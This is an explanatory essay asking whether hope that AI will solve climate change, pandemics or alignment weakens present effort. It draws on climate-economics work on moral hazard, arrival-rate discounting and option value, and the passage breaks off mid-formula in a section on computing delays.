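# Does Expecting Transformative AI Deter Present Efforts to Reduce Risk?

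## What it means for a hoped-for solution to deter action

People who expect a future technology to solve a problem may do less about that problem today. Climate researchers have argued over this possibility since before 2006, because some feared that talk of cooling the planet artificially would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Artificial intelligence now raises the same question about more problems, because some people expect it to end climate change, prevent or cure pandemics, or work out how to keep AI itself safe.

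Eric Schmidt, the former chairman and chief executive of Google, voiced this expectation at a summit on AI and energy in Washington, in remarks reported in October 2024. He said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that AI's demand for power would outweigh any gains in efficiency. Axios' *AI's race for the planet* (2024) quotes him as concluding, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers* gives a longer version, ending "and having the problem". That wording suggests Schmidt thought that constraining AI would deprive the world of AI's benefits and still leave it with climate change.

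Axios objected that a failed bet would leave no time for a second try. The scientist and author Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed to Schmidt's large financial stake in AI companies. Marcus also complained that Schmidt conflated the generative systems behind chatbots, which use most of the power, with specialised systems, which are more likely to help the climate. Other critics worry about how such hopes affect policy. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge warned that claims about AI as an aid to the green transition appeal to governments and may compromise their climate commitments. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, accuses technology companies of using AI's promised climate benefits to excuse their current emissions.

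Does expecting powerful AI lead people, companies and governments to do less about serious risks? When would doing less be the right response?

### The basic terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most research and other work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Schmidt did not say which he had in mind, but AI would need to be close to transformative to solve climate change.

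Present effort is the money, work, laws and restraint that people apply now to reduce a risk. The definition includes restraint because Schmidt was arguing against limits on the growth of AI.

Much of the best evidence on whether a promised remedy weakens present effort comes from climate policy, where researchers have spent years studying whether carbon removal or solar geoengineering weakens mitigation. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions at the source, for example by replacing a coal plant with wind turbines. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, by planting trees, running machines that capture the gas, or fertilising the ocean with iron so that plankton take up more carbon. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and most proposals involve spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. It would work fast,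 but it removes no greenhouse gas, so the oceans would go on acidifying, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return very quickly.

### Moral hazard, mitigation deterrence and justified substitution

Moral hazard means taking less care because one expects someone or something else to bear or repair the harm. The term comes from the nineteenth-century insurance industry, and its meaning was loose from the start. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021) recount in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* that some writers used it for owners who burned down their own property for the insurance money, and others for plain carelessness. Economists, including Kenneth Arrow, made the meaning more precise in the 1960s. In their sense, skipping an expensive sprinkler system because the building is insured is moral hazard, even if the owner would never commit arson.

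Moral hazard is real, but insurance does not always produce it. The law professor Albert Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, reviews strong evidence that health insurance raises the demand for medical care. Insurance against workplace accidents leads to longer claims and more reported accidents, but not necessarily to more injuries. One explanation is that insurers charge more to employers with poor safety records, so carelessness still costs employers money. Lin writes that one can predict moral hazard only if people respond rationally to incentives, control how much care they take, and regard the payout as adequate compensation for the loss.

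Expecting AI to solve a problem is only partly like having insurance. The owner of an insured building has a contract with a known payer, but nobody has signed a contract to deliver an AI that repairs the climate by a certain date. A cure that arrives in 2045 also would not compensate the people who die in an epidemic in 2035.

Mitigation deterrence occurs when the prospect of another remedy reduces or delays emission cuts, regardless of who causes this or why. Duncan McLaren (2016) discussed the idea for solar geoengineering in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018) applied it to carbon removal in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, and included unintended effects as well as deliberate ones. Scholars of carbon removal still dispute how to define the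 term. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, an online guide to the solar geoengineering debate, uses "displacement" instead because "deterrence" suggests a threat. For pandemics or AI safety, "deterrence" can refer to the same effect on other present efforts.

Neither term settles whether anyone has made a mistake. In *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering*, the philosopher Benjamin Hale (2010) examined fifteen versions of the moral hazard argument against geoengineering and concluded that each needs a separate argument to show what is wrong. If a filter removed all the harm from burning fuel, someone who objected to burning more would need another reason. The economist Gernot Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, gives the more familiar example of seat belts. They may lead people to drive faster, but faster driving has advantages, and a driver who is now safer at any given speed may be right to speed up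 a little.

Justified substitution means doing less now because a realistic estimate of a later solution makes present effort less valuable. The idea comes from the economics of substitute goods, where a buyer needs less of one product when another serves the same purpose. Markusson and colleagues argue that the risk of harm grows with the gap between how well people think a remedy can replace mitigation and how well it actually can. Even a remedy that matches mitigation's effect on temperature may lack its other benefits, such as the reduction in air pollution deaths that comes from cutting emissions at the source.

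### Deterrence as a claim about a counterfactual

A hoped-for solution deters action if people do less than they would have done without the promise of it. Low effort alone does not show this, because nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise.

Suppose a country pledges to cut its emissions by 50% and manages 25%, but would have managed 30% if nobody had ever mentioned AI. The prospect of AI then accounts for five points of the 25-point shortfall, and older causes such as cost and political opposition account for the other twenty. An observer who sees only the pledge and the result cannot tell how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

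The debate over climate adaptation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a hoped-for solution deters action or whether action would have stalled anyway. Adaptation means adjusting to a changed climate, for instance by building flood barriers. In the 1990s, many policymakers avoided the subject for fear that it would draw support away from mitigation. Al Gore called adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992. Lin concludes that the episode provides little data on whether adaptation undermines mitigation, because mitigation stalled even though adaptation was largely absent. Adaptation is now an accepted part of climate policy. According to SRM360, it is difficult to tell whether emissions would have fallen faster if governments had permanently sidelined both adaptation and carbon removal.

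The same caution applies to AI companies. Google's reported emissions rose by 48% between 2019 and 2023, according to the University of Cambridge, but a company can build data centres because they are profitable, without considering what AI might later do for the climate.

Schmidt argues that the world is too badly organised to meet its goals. If he is right, most of the failure would happen even if nobody placed any hope in AI, so that hope can deter little effort. His forecast could still do damage if officials heard it and gave up, but then despair about politics would be as much to blame as optimism about technology.

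### What a charge of deterrence must establish

Four things have to be true before anyone can fairly say that hope for a future solution has wrongly weakened present effort:

1. Someone promises that a future solution will remove or greatly reduce the problem.
2. Someone who controls present effort believes the promise, or uses it.
3. Present effort falls as a result.
4. The fall is larger than the solution's real prospects justify.

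The words "or uses it" matter because a promise can deter action even if nobody believes it. Lin quotes the psychologist Max Bazerman, who wrote in 2006 that belief in a coming technology supplies "a continuing excuse for the failure to act". A politician who wants to block a carbon tax can cite future AI without expecting much from it.

Take the same country again, and imagine that its parliament is debating a carbon tax in the week that the head of an AI company gives a speech. The chain can break at any point:

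- The speech was about using AI to run the electricity grid more efficiently, and only the newspapers turned it into a promise to solve climate change. No promise exists.
- The speech did promise a solution, but the members of parliament thought it was a sales pitch and ignored it. Nobody with control over the tax took it up.
- Several members quoted the speech and voted against the tax, as they had meant to do all along. Effort did not fall because of the promise.
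- Parliament passed a slightly lower tax, and the reduction matched a careful estimate of what AI would contribute. Effort fell, but this is justified substitution.

Real cases fail to show deterrence for similar reasons. Critics of ocean fertilisation experiments feared that the research would create enthusiasm for the technique. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* reports that the experiments had the opposite effect, and Lin describes their yields as far below what theory had suggested, which left policymakers little reason to believe in the technique. In 2008, while Congress was fighting over a climate bill, Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, presented geoengineering as an alternative to emission cuts. He plainly made the promise of a solution and used it, but Wagner remarks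 that this is exactly what Gingrich would say, and the bill's opponents may not have needed the argument.

Whether a fall in effort is too large depends partly on how much effort was being made before. Suppose a 50% cut would be worth its cost for the country above if AI gave no help, and a realistic estimate of AI's help lowers that figure to 45%. A country on course for 50% could reasonably ease off by five points, but this one was on course for 30%, so the prospect of AI gives it no reason to ease off. Markusson and colleagues regard mitigation as already too slow to avoid dangerous climate change. If they are right, much of the world is also doing too little, and even a sound forecast of future help would justify little or no reduction in effort.

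A realistic estimate of a hoped-for solution includes its arrival rate (the chance per year that it appears, given that it has not appeared yet), how well it would work, and how much lasting harm builds up before it comes. It also includes option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which can favour either waiting or acting.

Two criticisms from the climate literature bear on this test. Markusson and colleagues think that researchers focus too much on individual decision-makers, because deterrence can emerge from many small acts, shared assumptions and economic interests without any one person deciding to do less. The test can allow for this if "someone" may be a whole industry or a body of officials, though the evidence is then harder to gather. Jebari and colleagues object to the question itself. They argue that talk of moral hazard makes people think of the remedies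 as rivals, when governments can pursue several at once and add policies that keep effort up. Some optimists about AI do call for other measures too. In its *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024), written after it hosted Schmidt's summit, the Special Competitive Studies Project expects AI to make energy systems more efficient and in the same list calls for a national programme to rebuild the electricity grid. Hope for AI therefore cannot count as evidence of deterrence until someone has shown what happened to effort.

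### The clarion-call effect

Hearing of a drastic remedy can also increase effort by making people take the problem more seriously, which is known as the clarion-call effect. McLaren calls this possibility "mitigation galvanization". Wagner suggests that people who learn that serious scientists are discussing dimming the sun may conclude that climate change must be worse than they thought. Jebari and colleagues use the example of a sea wall, which can make people feel safe enough to go on polluting or can remind them every day that the sea is rising. Some people may reduce their effort while others increase it, and a study that measures only the average will then show only the net change.

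Lin doubts that the effect is strong, since the prospect of flooded coasts has not produced a rush to cut emissions. Experiments on geoengineering have mostly found little effect on the public in either direction. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, by Merk and Wagner, reports one such experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook. It is uncertain whether the prospect of AI would alarm people into cutting emissions at all, because Wagner's explanation depends on a remedy that frightens people, and those who promise that AI will solve climate change usually present it as good news.

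### Climate, biosecurity and alignment

The test applies to all three problems that people hope to leave to AI, but AI is not related to each in the same way. In climate policy and biosecurity (protecting people against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease), AI is a hoped-for remedy for problems it did not create. Coal plants would warm the planet and influenza would spread even if nobody had ever built a computer. The climate problem is not entirely separate from AI, because data centres cause nearly 1.5% of global emissions by the University of Cambridge's figures. Still, if AI helps less than hoped, the world will have much the same problems as before and less time to deal with them.

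Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. For the alignment problem, AI is both the hoped-for remedy and the source of the risk. Rapid progress in AI could bring a climate solution sooner, but it also leaves less time to finish alignment research. Deferral means deliberately leaving a problem for later AI to solve. A government that defers part of its climate effort is betting that a capable enough system will arrive. A company that defers alignment research is also betting that it can trust that system to do the work, even though the research needed to make it trustworthy is unfinished.

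## How much less effort an uncertain future solution justifies

Economists already put a value on avoiding one tonne of carbon dioxide, so for climate change a short calculation can show how large a fall in present effort would count as justified substitution. The prospect of a solution lowers that value, so a government that weighs costs against benefits should pay less to avoid each tonne.

### The value of avoiding one tonne

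Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide in the air does damage worth D dollars a year at first. Oceans and plants slowly absorb the gas, so the yearly damage shrinks at a decay rate, d. People also value a later benefit less than an earlier one, and the discount rate, r, measures how much less for each year of delay. Damage done t years from now therefore counts today as D × e^(−(r + d)t). Adding up all future years gives the value of avoiding the tonne:

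D / (r + d)

Now suppose that a complete and permanent solution might appear. From that day on the tonne does no more harm, perhaps because machines can take it out of the air for almost nothing. If the arrival rate, a, stays constant, the chance that the world is still waiting after t years is e^(−at). Avoiding the tonne brings a benefit in year t only if the world is still waiting, so the benefit for each year shrinks by that factor and the total becomes:

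D / (r + d + a)

With a discount rate of 2% and a decay rate of 0.5%, avoiding the tonne is worth 40D if no solution ever comes. An arrival rate of 5% a year lowers that value by 67%, to 13.3D. If D is one dollar, the most a government should pay to avoid the tonne drops from $40 to about $13.

Someone who really expects a complete solution at that rate is therefore right to do much less about emissions now. The discount rate changes how much the value of avoiding a tonne falls, but not whether it falls. At a 1% discount rate, avoiding a tonne is worth more to begin with (66.7D), but the prospect of a solution removes 77% of that value because more of it lies in the distant future. At 4%, it removes 53%.

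### Substitutes that arrive at an uncertain date

Economists found the same rule in the 1970s while studying oil and other resources that can run out. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal examined a special case in 1974, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, gave a more general version. The owner of an oil field can leave the oil in the ground, or sell it and buy a bond that pays interest at rate r. If nobody will ever invent a substitute, leaving the oil in the ground pays as well as the bond only if the oil price rises at rate r. If somebody might invent a substitute at any time, such as controlled nuclear fusion, the owner risks a sudden loss, and the price has to rise faster to make up for it:

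r + a × (1 − fallback price / current price)

The fallback price is what the oil would be worth just after the invention. Dasgupta and Heal studied the case in which the invention would make the oil worthless, so the price must rise at r + a. The arrival rate then has the same effect as a higher discount rate, as it does for the tonne of carbon dioxide.

The general version also covers solutions that cost money. For carbon, the fallback price corresponds to the cost of removing a tonne once the technology exists. Suppose the tonne is worth $40 without a solution, and AI will eventually make it possible to remove it for $10. Avoiding the tonne today then saves somebody $10 later, so its value falls to $20, rather than to the $13 it would be worth if removal were free.

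Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that no single "certainty equivalent" date can replace an uncertain one, and that using the average date can cause large errors. If the solution has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 20 years. A planner who assumed it would arrive in exactly 20 years would value the tonne at 15.7D instead of 13.3D. The planner would also ignore the solution when valuing a measure that lasts only five years, even though it could arrive next year and make the measure unnecessary.

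Their model separates the date of an invention from the date when people start to use it. If plenty of cheap oil remains, people don't use the new technology until the price of oil rises to the cost of the substitute. By the same reasoning, countries with cheap coal could go on burning it for years after an AI system designed a working fusion plant, unless a carbon price made coal expensive.

### Solutions that may never come or only partly work

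The formula so far assumes that the solution is certain to come eventually. Let p be the chance that it ever comes, and s the share of the damage that it removes. The value of avoiding a tonne then falls by the fraction:

p × s × a / (r + d + a)

If there is only a 50% chance that the solution ever comes, the justified effort falls by 33% instead of 67%. If the solution would also remove only half the damage, the fall is 17%. The 50% estimate should itself decline over time, because each year without a solution is some evidence that none is coming. After 14 years without one, a person who began at 50% should have dropped to about 33%, and should be putting more effort into cutting emissions than at the start.

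These figures describe the value of cutting one tonne when everything else stays the same. The right amount of total effort falls by less, because if people cut emissions less, the planet gets hotter and each further tonne does more damage if no solution arrives. Emmerling and Tavoni (2013), in *Geoengineering and Abatement*, found that the best level of emission cuts declines as solar geoengineering becomes more likely to work, but slowly at first, so large reductions in effort are optimal only if success is very likely.

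A simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose a country with no hope of a solution should cut its emissions by half, because at that point the rising cost of cutting one more tonne equals the falling damage from emitting it. Suppose also that the cost rises as quickly as the damage falls. A 50% chance of a complete solution halves the expected damage from any level of emissions, but the best cut drops only from a half to a third. At a 90% chance, the best cut is 9%.

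A VoxEU column puts the optimal carbon price at $29 a tonne, falling to $19 if geoengineering is possible, but does not present this as a reason to delay emission cuts significantly. Solar geoengineering is a better-defined prospect than a climate solution from AI, since its advocates can name the particles and aircraft it would use. But the cost of catching up after relying on a solution that fails rises in the same way whatever the solution was.

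### Near benefits and distant ones

Many measures protect people for only a few years. For example, suppose a stock of protective masks lasts five years and is worth D dollars a year during that time. With a discount rate of 2%, the stock is worth 4.76D if no solution is coming. An arrival rate of 5% lowers this by about 11%, to 4.22D. The same belief about AI lowered the value of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide by 67%.

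If the chance of a solution arriving is 5% a year, a benefit due in one year loses 5% of its value, a benefit due in ten years loses 39%, and a benefit due in fifty years loses 92%. Expecting a solution should therefore reduce the value placed on distant benefits much more than on near ones. A government that expected AI to transform the world in the 2040s would have more reason to cut spending on protecting the coastline of 2100 than to cancel its flood warnings.

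Burning less coal soon makes the air cleaner. A forecast about the 2040s does not reduce that benefit, so the value of closing a coal plant should fall by a smaller percentage than the value of avoiding its carbon dioxide emissions.

### What AI forecasts imply about the arrival rate

An arrival rate of 5% a year means an even chance that the solution appears within about 14 years, or by late 2040. This is close to a cautious forecast of when AI will be able to do all human work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as the median date for full automation.

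Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts a much earlier arrival, with AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. If this means an even chance by the end of 2030, the arrival rate is about 17% a year. Avoiding a tonne would then be worth only 5D, 87% less than if no solution were expected. The stock of masks would lose about a third of its value.

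A constant rate is a simplification. Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert. A steady 5% a year would give only about 10% by then. Forecasts like Erdil's imply a higher rate in the next few years and a lower one afterwards, so near-term benefits are somewhat less valuable than the simple formula suggests.

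None of these people was forecasting a solution to climate change. The carbon dioxide will still be in the air when AI can do all human work, and somebody will have to invent a cheap way to remove it or to replace fossil fuels, build the plants, find land and energy for them, and persuade governments to pay. Patel's forecast is based largely on AI's success in mathematics and on how closely AI research resembles mathematics, since researchers in both fields can test many well-defined ideas quickly. A carbon removal industry has to work in the physical world, where Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

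Forecasts of automation therefore give an upper bound on how quickly automation could deliver a climate solution. A specialised system might produce a useful technology earlier, but that is a separate possibility. One economic model, *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), treats fusion power and carbon removal as separate breakthroughs that arrive at random. One variant uses average waits of 40 and 50 years, or rates of 2.5% and 2% a year. If a complete solution arrived at those rates, the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions would fall by 50% and 44% respectively. In the model, the arrival of fusion also raises the yearly chance of a carbon removal breakthrough by one percentage point, but some variants weaken or remove this link because cheap energy may not be enough to make removal work.

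Slow deployment makes a future solution reduce the value of present efforts by less, even if the invention comes easily. If full automation has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and the world then needs another 20 years to build the solution while the tonne keeps doing harm, the value of avoiding the tonne falls by 40% instead of 67%. If the solution also has only a 50% chance of ever coming, and removes only half the damage, the value falls by just 10%. The stock of masks loses no value, because it expires before any such solution could be ready.

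Powerful AI could also arrive soon and do harm. In the debate that Patel hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. He added that people will probably lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially. In the formula, a catastrophe that left nobody alive to suffer from warming would lower the value of avoiding a tonne exactly as a solution would. An arrival rate based on a forecast like Kokotajlo's therefore needs to exclude the outcomes in which AI arrives and does not help.

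### Damage that a later solution cannot undo

The formula assumes that all harm from the tonne stops when the solution arrives, but some harm would continue. Removing carbon dioxide does not bring back an extinct species, and an ice sheet that has passed a tipping point (a threshold beyond which change continues by itself) may keep melting after temperatures fall.

Suppose the world will cross such a threshold in ten years unless it cuts emissions, and no later technology can reverse the result. At an arrival rate of 5%, a solution has a 39% chance of coming in time. The benefit of staying below the threshold therefore keeps 61% of its value, while the ordinary benefit of avoiding a tonne keeps 33%. If the solution takes ten years or more to build, it cannot come in time, and staying below the threshold keeps its full value.

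When economists add a risk of irreversible tipping to a standard climate model, the value of each tonne of emissions avoided rises and emission cuts come earlier. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) cautions that the size of this increase depends on how the modeller sets the risk, so the result supports precaution but doesn't provide a universal multiplier.

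### AI that raises emissions

AI could also make each tonne more harmful or increase the number of tonnes emitted. Suppose its arrival doubled the yearly damage from a tonne instead of ending it, perhaps because a much richer economy had more to lose. With an arrival rate of 5% and an unchanged discount rate, avoiding the tonne today would be worth 67% more than if AI never came.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a widely used model that links the world economy to the climate. In their version, AI speeds up innovation and automates work, which makes the economy grow. It uses a lot of energy, but it also lowers emissions elsewhere and helps people adapt to a warmer climate. The model includes two kinds of AI:

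- AI with effects like those of earlier information technology keeps growth in income per person at about 2.1% a year. Without AI, growth slows to 1.8% by 2100.
- AI with effects like those of an industrial revolution raises growth to 4.1% a year by 2100, which comes closer to transformative AI.

Both kinds of AI increase emissions if climate policy stays weak. Yearly emissions in 2100 are 61.8 billion tonnes without AI, 76.2 billion with modest AI and 111.1 billion with revolutionary AI. Modest AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100, while revolutionary AI adds 0.8°C, bringing the total to 4.2°C. To cancel its extra emissions, revolutionary AI would have to make the world economy about 90% less carbon-intensive, which Ye and colleagues consider unlikely.

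The carbon prices that the model recommends are more mixed. In dollars per tonne:

| Goal and type of AI | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance of costs and benefits, no AI | 69 | 132 | 356 |
| Best balance, modest AI | 53 | 105 | 291 |
| Best balance, revolutionary AI | 36 | 105 | 557 |
| Warming below 2°C, no AI | 105 | 222 | 524 |
| Warming below 2°C, modest AI | 98 | 226 | 521 |
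| Warming below 2°C, revolutionary AI | 171 | 677 | 481 |

If the aim is to balance costs and benefits, the prospect of revolutionary AI nearly halves today's best carbon price, from $69 to $36. AI's help with adaptation probably explains part of the fall. Models of this kind also tend to give less weight to losses to much richer people. By 2100, however, the price is more than 50% higher than it would be without AI.

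If governments have instead committed to keeping warming below 2°C, revolutionary AI raises today's price from $105 to $171, because faster growth would use up the remaining room for emissions sooner. Two people with the same forecast of AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions about present effort if only one of them treats the temperature target as a firm limit.

Most governments have no reason to relax, even at the lowest of these prices. The model's weak policy starts with a world average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 and raises it by 2.5% a year, to about $7 in 2025. The best price with revolutionary AI is roughly five times as high. Staying with weak policy also does much more damage if AI succeeds. Ye and colleagues estimate that, with revolutionary AI, the climate losses under weak policy equal a permanent 23% cut in consumption, measured against a path without AI. The best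 carbon price reduces this to about 1%.

In the study, AI brings steady, limited improvements, and breakthroughs such as nearly free carbon removal cannot occur. The results therefore describe what happens if powerful AI arrives but the hoped-for solution does not, and they leave open whether AI will solve climate change. They also depend heavily on how much harm warming is assumed to do. With other published damage estimates, the best 2025 price with revolutionary AI ranges from $19 to $313, a far wider spread than AI itself produces.

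AI could also weaken emission cuts by making adaptation cheaper. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a policymaker who decides how much renewable power to build for AI and a developer who then decides how capable to make the AI. In the model, more capable AI needs more electricity but also reduces climate damage, for example through better forecasts and disaster response.

The outcome depends on whether the market value of AI rises faster than its energy needs. If it does, the developer builds the most capable system possible, even on fossil power. As the climate worsens, the policymaker also wants that system because it helps with adaptation, and builds enough renewable power to make it viable but not enough to run it cleanly. Gui and Dai call this the adaptation trap. If energy needs rise faster than market value, the developer watches energy costs closely, and a worsening climate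 can lead the policymaker to build enough renewable power for all of AI's needs.

In a scenario based on the United States between 2023 and 2025, contracts for renewable power cover only 0.6% of AI's energy use. In a scenario based on the European Union, AI runs entirely on renewable power but reaches only 58.5% of the maximum capability. The estimates of market value growth rest on three yearly observations per region, and other methods can reverse the results for China and the European Union, so the American scenario has firmer support than the European one.

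AI that makes renewable power cheaper does not always help. In the scenario based on China, Gui and Dai found that a 10% reduction in the cost of renewable investment made the adaptation trap begin earlier, when the stock of emissions was 5.5 billion tonnes above a safe benchmark instead of 8.8 billion. Cheaper clean power made the most capable AI more attractive, and fossil fuels supplied part of the extra electricity. A cost reduction large enough for all AI to run on renewable power would avoid this.

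The policymaker in this model maximizes welfare by stopping short of fully clean power, given how the developer will respond, so the choice is a form of justified substitution even though emissions continue. But the policymaker has less reason to accept fossil-powered AI if AI helps people adapt less than the model assumes. Gui and Dai assume that the most capable AI reduces climate damage by 15%, based on an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that AI could cut average losses from natural hazards by up to that amount.

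## When waiting keeps options open and when it closes them

The arrival-rate formula leaves out what people learn while they wait. A government that postpones a decision may learn by next year whether the hoped-for technology works, and choose better as a result. This option value can be a good reason to delay, but only if the government can still do next year what it could have done today.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied this problem using plans for a ring road through public forests near Paris. The government could build the road later, but it could not restore an old forest after paving it. Suppose the road is worth 60, the forest is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and ecologists will know which in a year. An official who uses the forest's average value, 50, builds the road at once for a net gain of 10. An official who waits builds only if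 the forest proves worthless, and so gains 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than building at once, minus whatever drivers lose during the year.

Henry proved that officials who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached a similar conclusion about developing wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, published the same year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses their narrower term "quasi-option value" for what a decision-maker gains by learning more before making an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and new information will arrive in time. If the ecologists were never going to finish their survey, the official would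 gain nothing by waiting for it.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in a 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. A company that builds a factory usually cannot get its money back, but it can often build the factory later. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains that these two facts make it valuable to wait for news about prices and costs. A project that looks slightly profitable today may therefore be worth postponing.

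### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

A government that orders power companies to replace their coal plants cannot recover the money if a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide appears five years later. But emissions are also hard to reverse, because much of the gas stays in the air for a very long time. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the money spent on early action a sunk cost, which favours waiting, and the lasting damage avoided a "sunk benefit", which favours acting. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out both effects.

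Pindyck's simplest model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. A government can pay a fixed sum to end emissions permanently, at any time it likes. The yearly damage from each unit of pollution moves up and down at random, with no overall trend. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend action as soon as the damage avoided equals the cost. The model instead recommends waiting until the damage reaches that level multiplied by:

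γ / (γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the damage varies from year to year. With a discount rate of 4% and variation of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice as high as the ordinary test requires. With variation of 10%, the multiplier is about 1.4. Waiting has value because the government can still act later if damage rises, but cannot get its money back if it acts and damage then falls.

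Two assumptions favor this result. The first is that damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, so a tonne emitted during the wait does harm but cannot push the climate past a tipping point. The second is that the government must choose between ending all emissions and doing nothing. Real governments can start with small cuts, or use a carbon tax that a later parliament can repeal, although a repeal would not refund what companies had already spent because of the tax.

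Other models include both irreversibilities and give less definite results. In Charles Kolstad's 1992 model, people learn about the damage from a permanent pollutant between one period and the next. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to emit less at the start, because people can always emit more later. If some of the cost is sunk, the prospect of learning can either raise or lower early emissions. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) describes a tension between emitting too little today and investing too little in pollution control. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of learning does not always justify lower emissions, even when the emissions rather than the investment are irreversible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* partly defends the older view. It finds that irreversibility favours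 caution in more cases than economists generally recognise.

Believing that AI will soon settle many open questions is not enough to determine whether the case for waiting or the case for acting early is stronger. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, notes that both the cost and the benefit of early action grow when people expect to learn quickly. If a government will know by 2031 whether AI can make carbon removal cheap, it has more reason to postpone an expensive plant that would run for forty years. But it also has more reason to avoid emissions that would cross a tipping point before 2031, because after that it could prevent less of the damage with what it had learned.

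Waiting can also involve sunk costs. A utility that postpones a wind farm may build a gas plant in the meantime, and once the plant exists, its owners will want to run it for decades.

### Acting, waiting and hedging

A small example shows how the two irreversibilities can reverse a decision. Suppose a government can solve a problem now for 60. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that a new technology will let it solve the problem for 10. Without the technology, it will have to rush, and the solution will cost 90. Waiting therefore costs 50 on average, which is less than the cost of acting now.

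Now suppose the technology is just as likely as before, but the problem also causes an irreversible loss of 20 during the wait, such as the extinction of a species. The average loss from waiting is then 70, so acting now is better.

The government's third choice is to hedge by making a smaller effort now, so that less depends on whether the technology arrives. The hedge costs 15 today, cuts the loss during the wait from 20 to 5, and limits the cost of a late solution to 50 if the technology doesn't arrive. For climate change, a hedge might mean closing the oldest coal plants and training people to build clean ones, while leaving the most expensive emissions cuts, such as those in aviation, for later.

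| Choice | Total cost if the technology arrives | Total cost if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, with no loss meanwhile | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Wait, with a loss of 20 meanwhile | 30 | 110 | 70 |
| Hedge | 30 | 70 | 50 |

Once waiting involves the loss of 20, the hedge beats both acting and waiting. These numbers are favorable to the hedge, since its cost of 15 is exactly offset by the losses it prevents during the wait, which makes the cheaper late solution available at no net cost. But the hedge would still be the best choice if it cost anything less than 25.

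If waiting causes no loss, it beats acting now when the chance of the technology is above 37.5%. With the loss of 20, the chance has to be above 62.5%. Two officials who both put the chance at 50% can disagree about whether to wait if only one of them expects lasting harm in the meantime.

Better forecasts are worth less when a government can hedge. Without a hedge, a government facing the loss of 20 would act now, at a cost of 60. If it knew in advance whether the technology was coming, it would wait if it was and act if it wasn't, at an average cost of 45, so the forecast would be worth 15. With a hedge, the government's expected cost is already down to 50, so the same forecast is worth 5. This matters for AI because people disagree widely about when it will gain particular capabilities.

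### The wait calculation

Some problems are better left for later. Andrew Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) examines when travellers should set out for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If they leave too early, people who leave later in a faster ship will overtake them, but if they wait too long, they will arrive after those who left earlier. Kennedy calls the temptation to keep postponing the trip an "incentive trap" and shows that there is still a best time to go. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reports his result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the travellers should leave in about 635 years and spend 145 years on the way.

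The best time to leave depends heavily on how fast ships improve. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) applies the calculation to plans for very light, laser-driven probes that could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. Vehicle speeds have historically grown by about 4.7% a year, and at that rate waiting no longer helps once the journey time falls to about 20 years.

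Computing offers a version on a human scale. Five astronomers at the University of Arizona, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. If the astronomers wait s months before buying, the calculation will be finished after:

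s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

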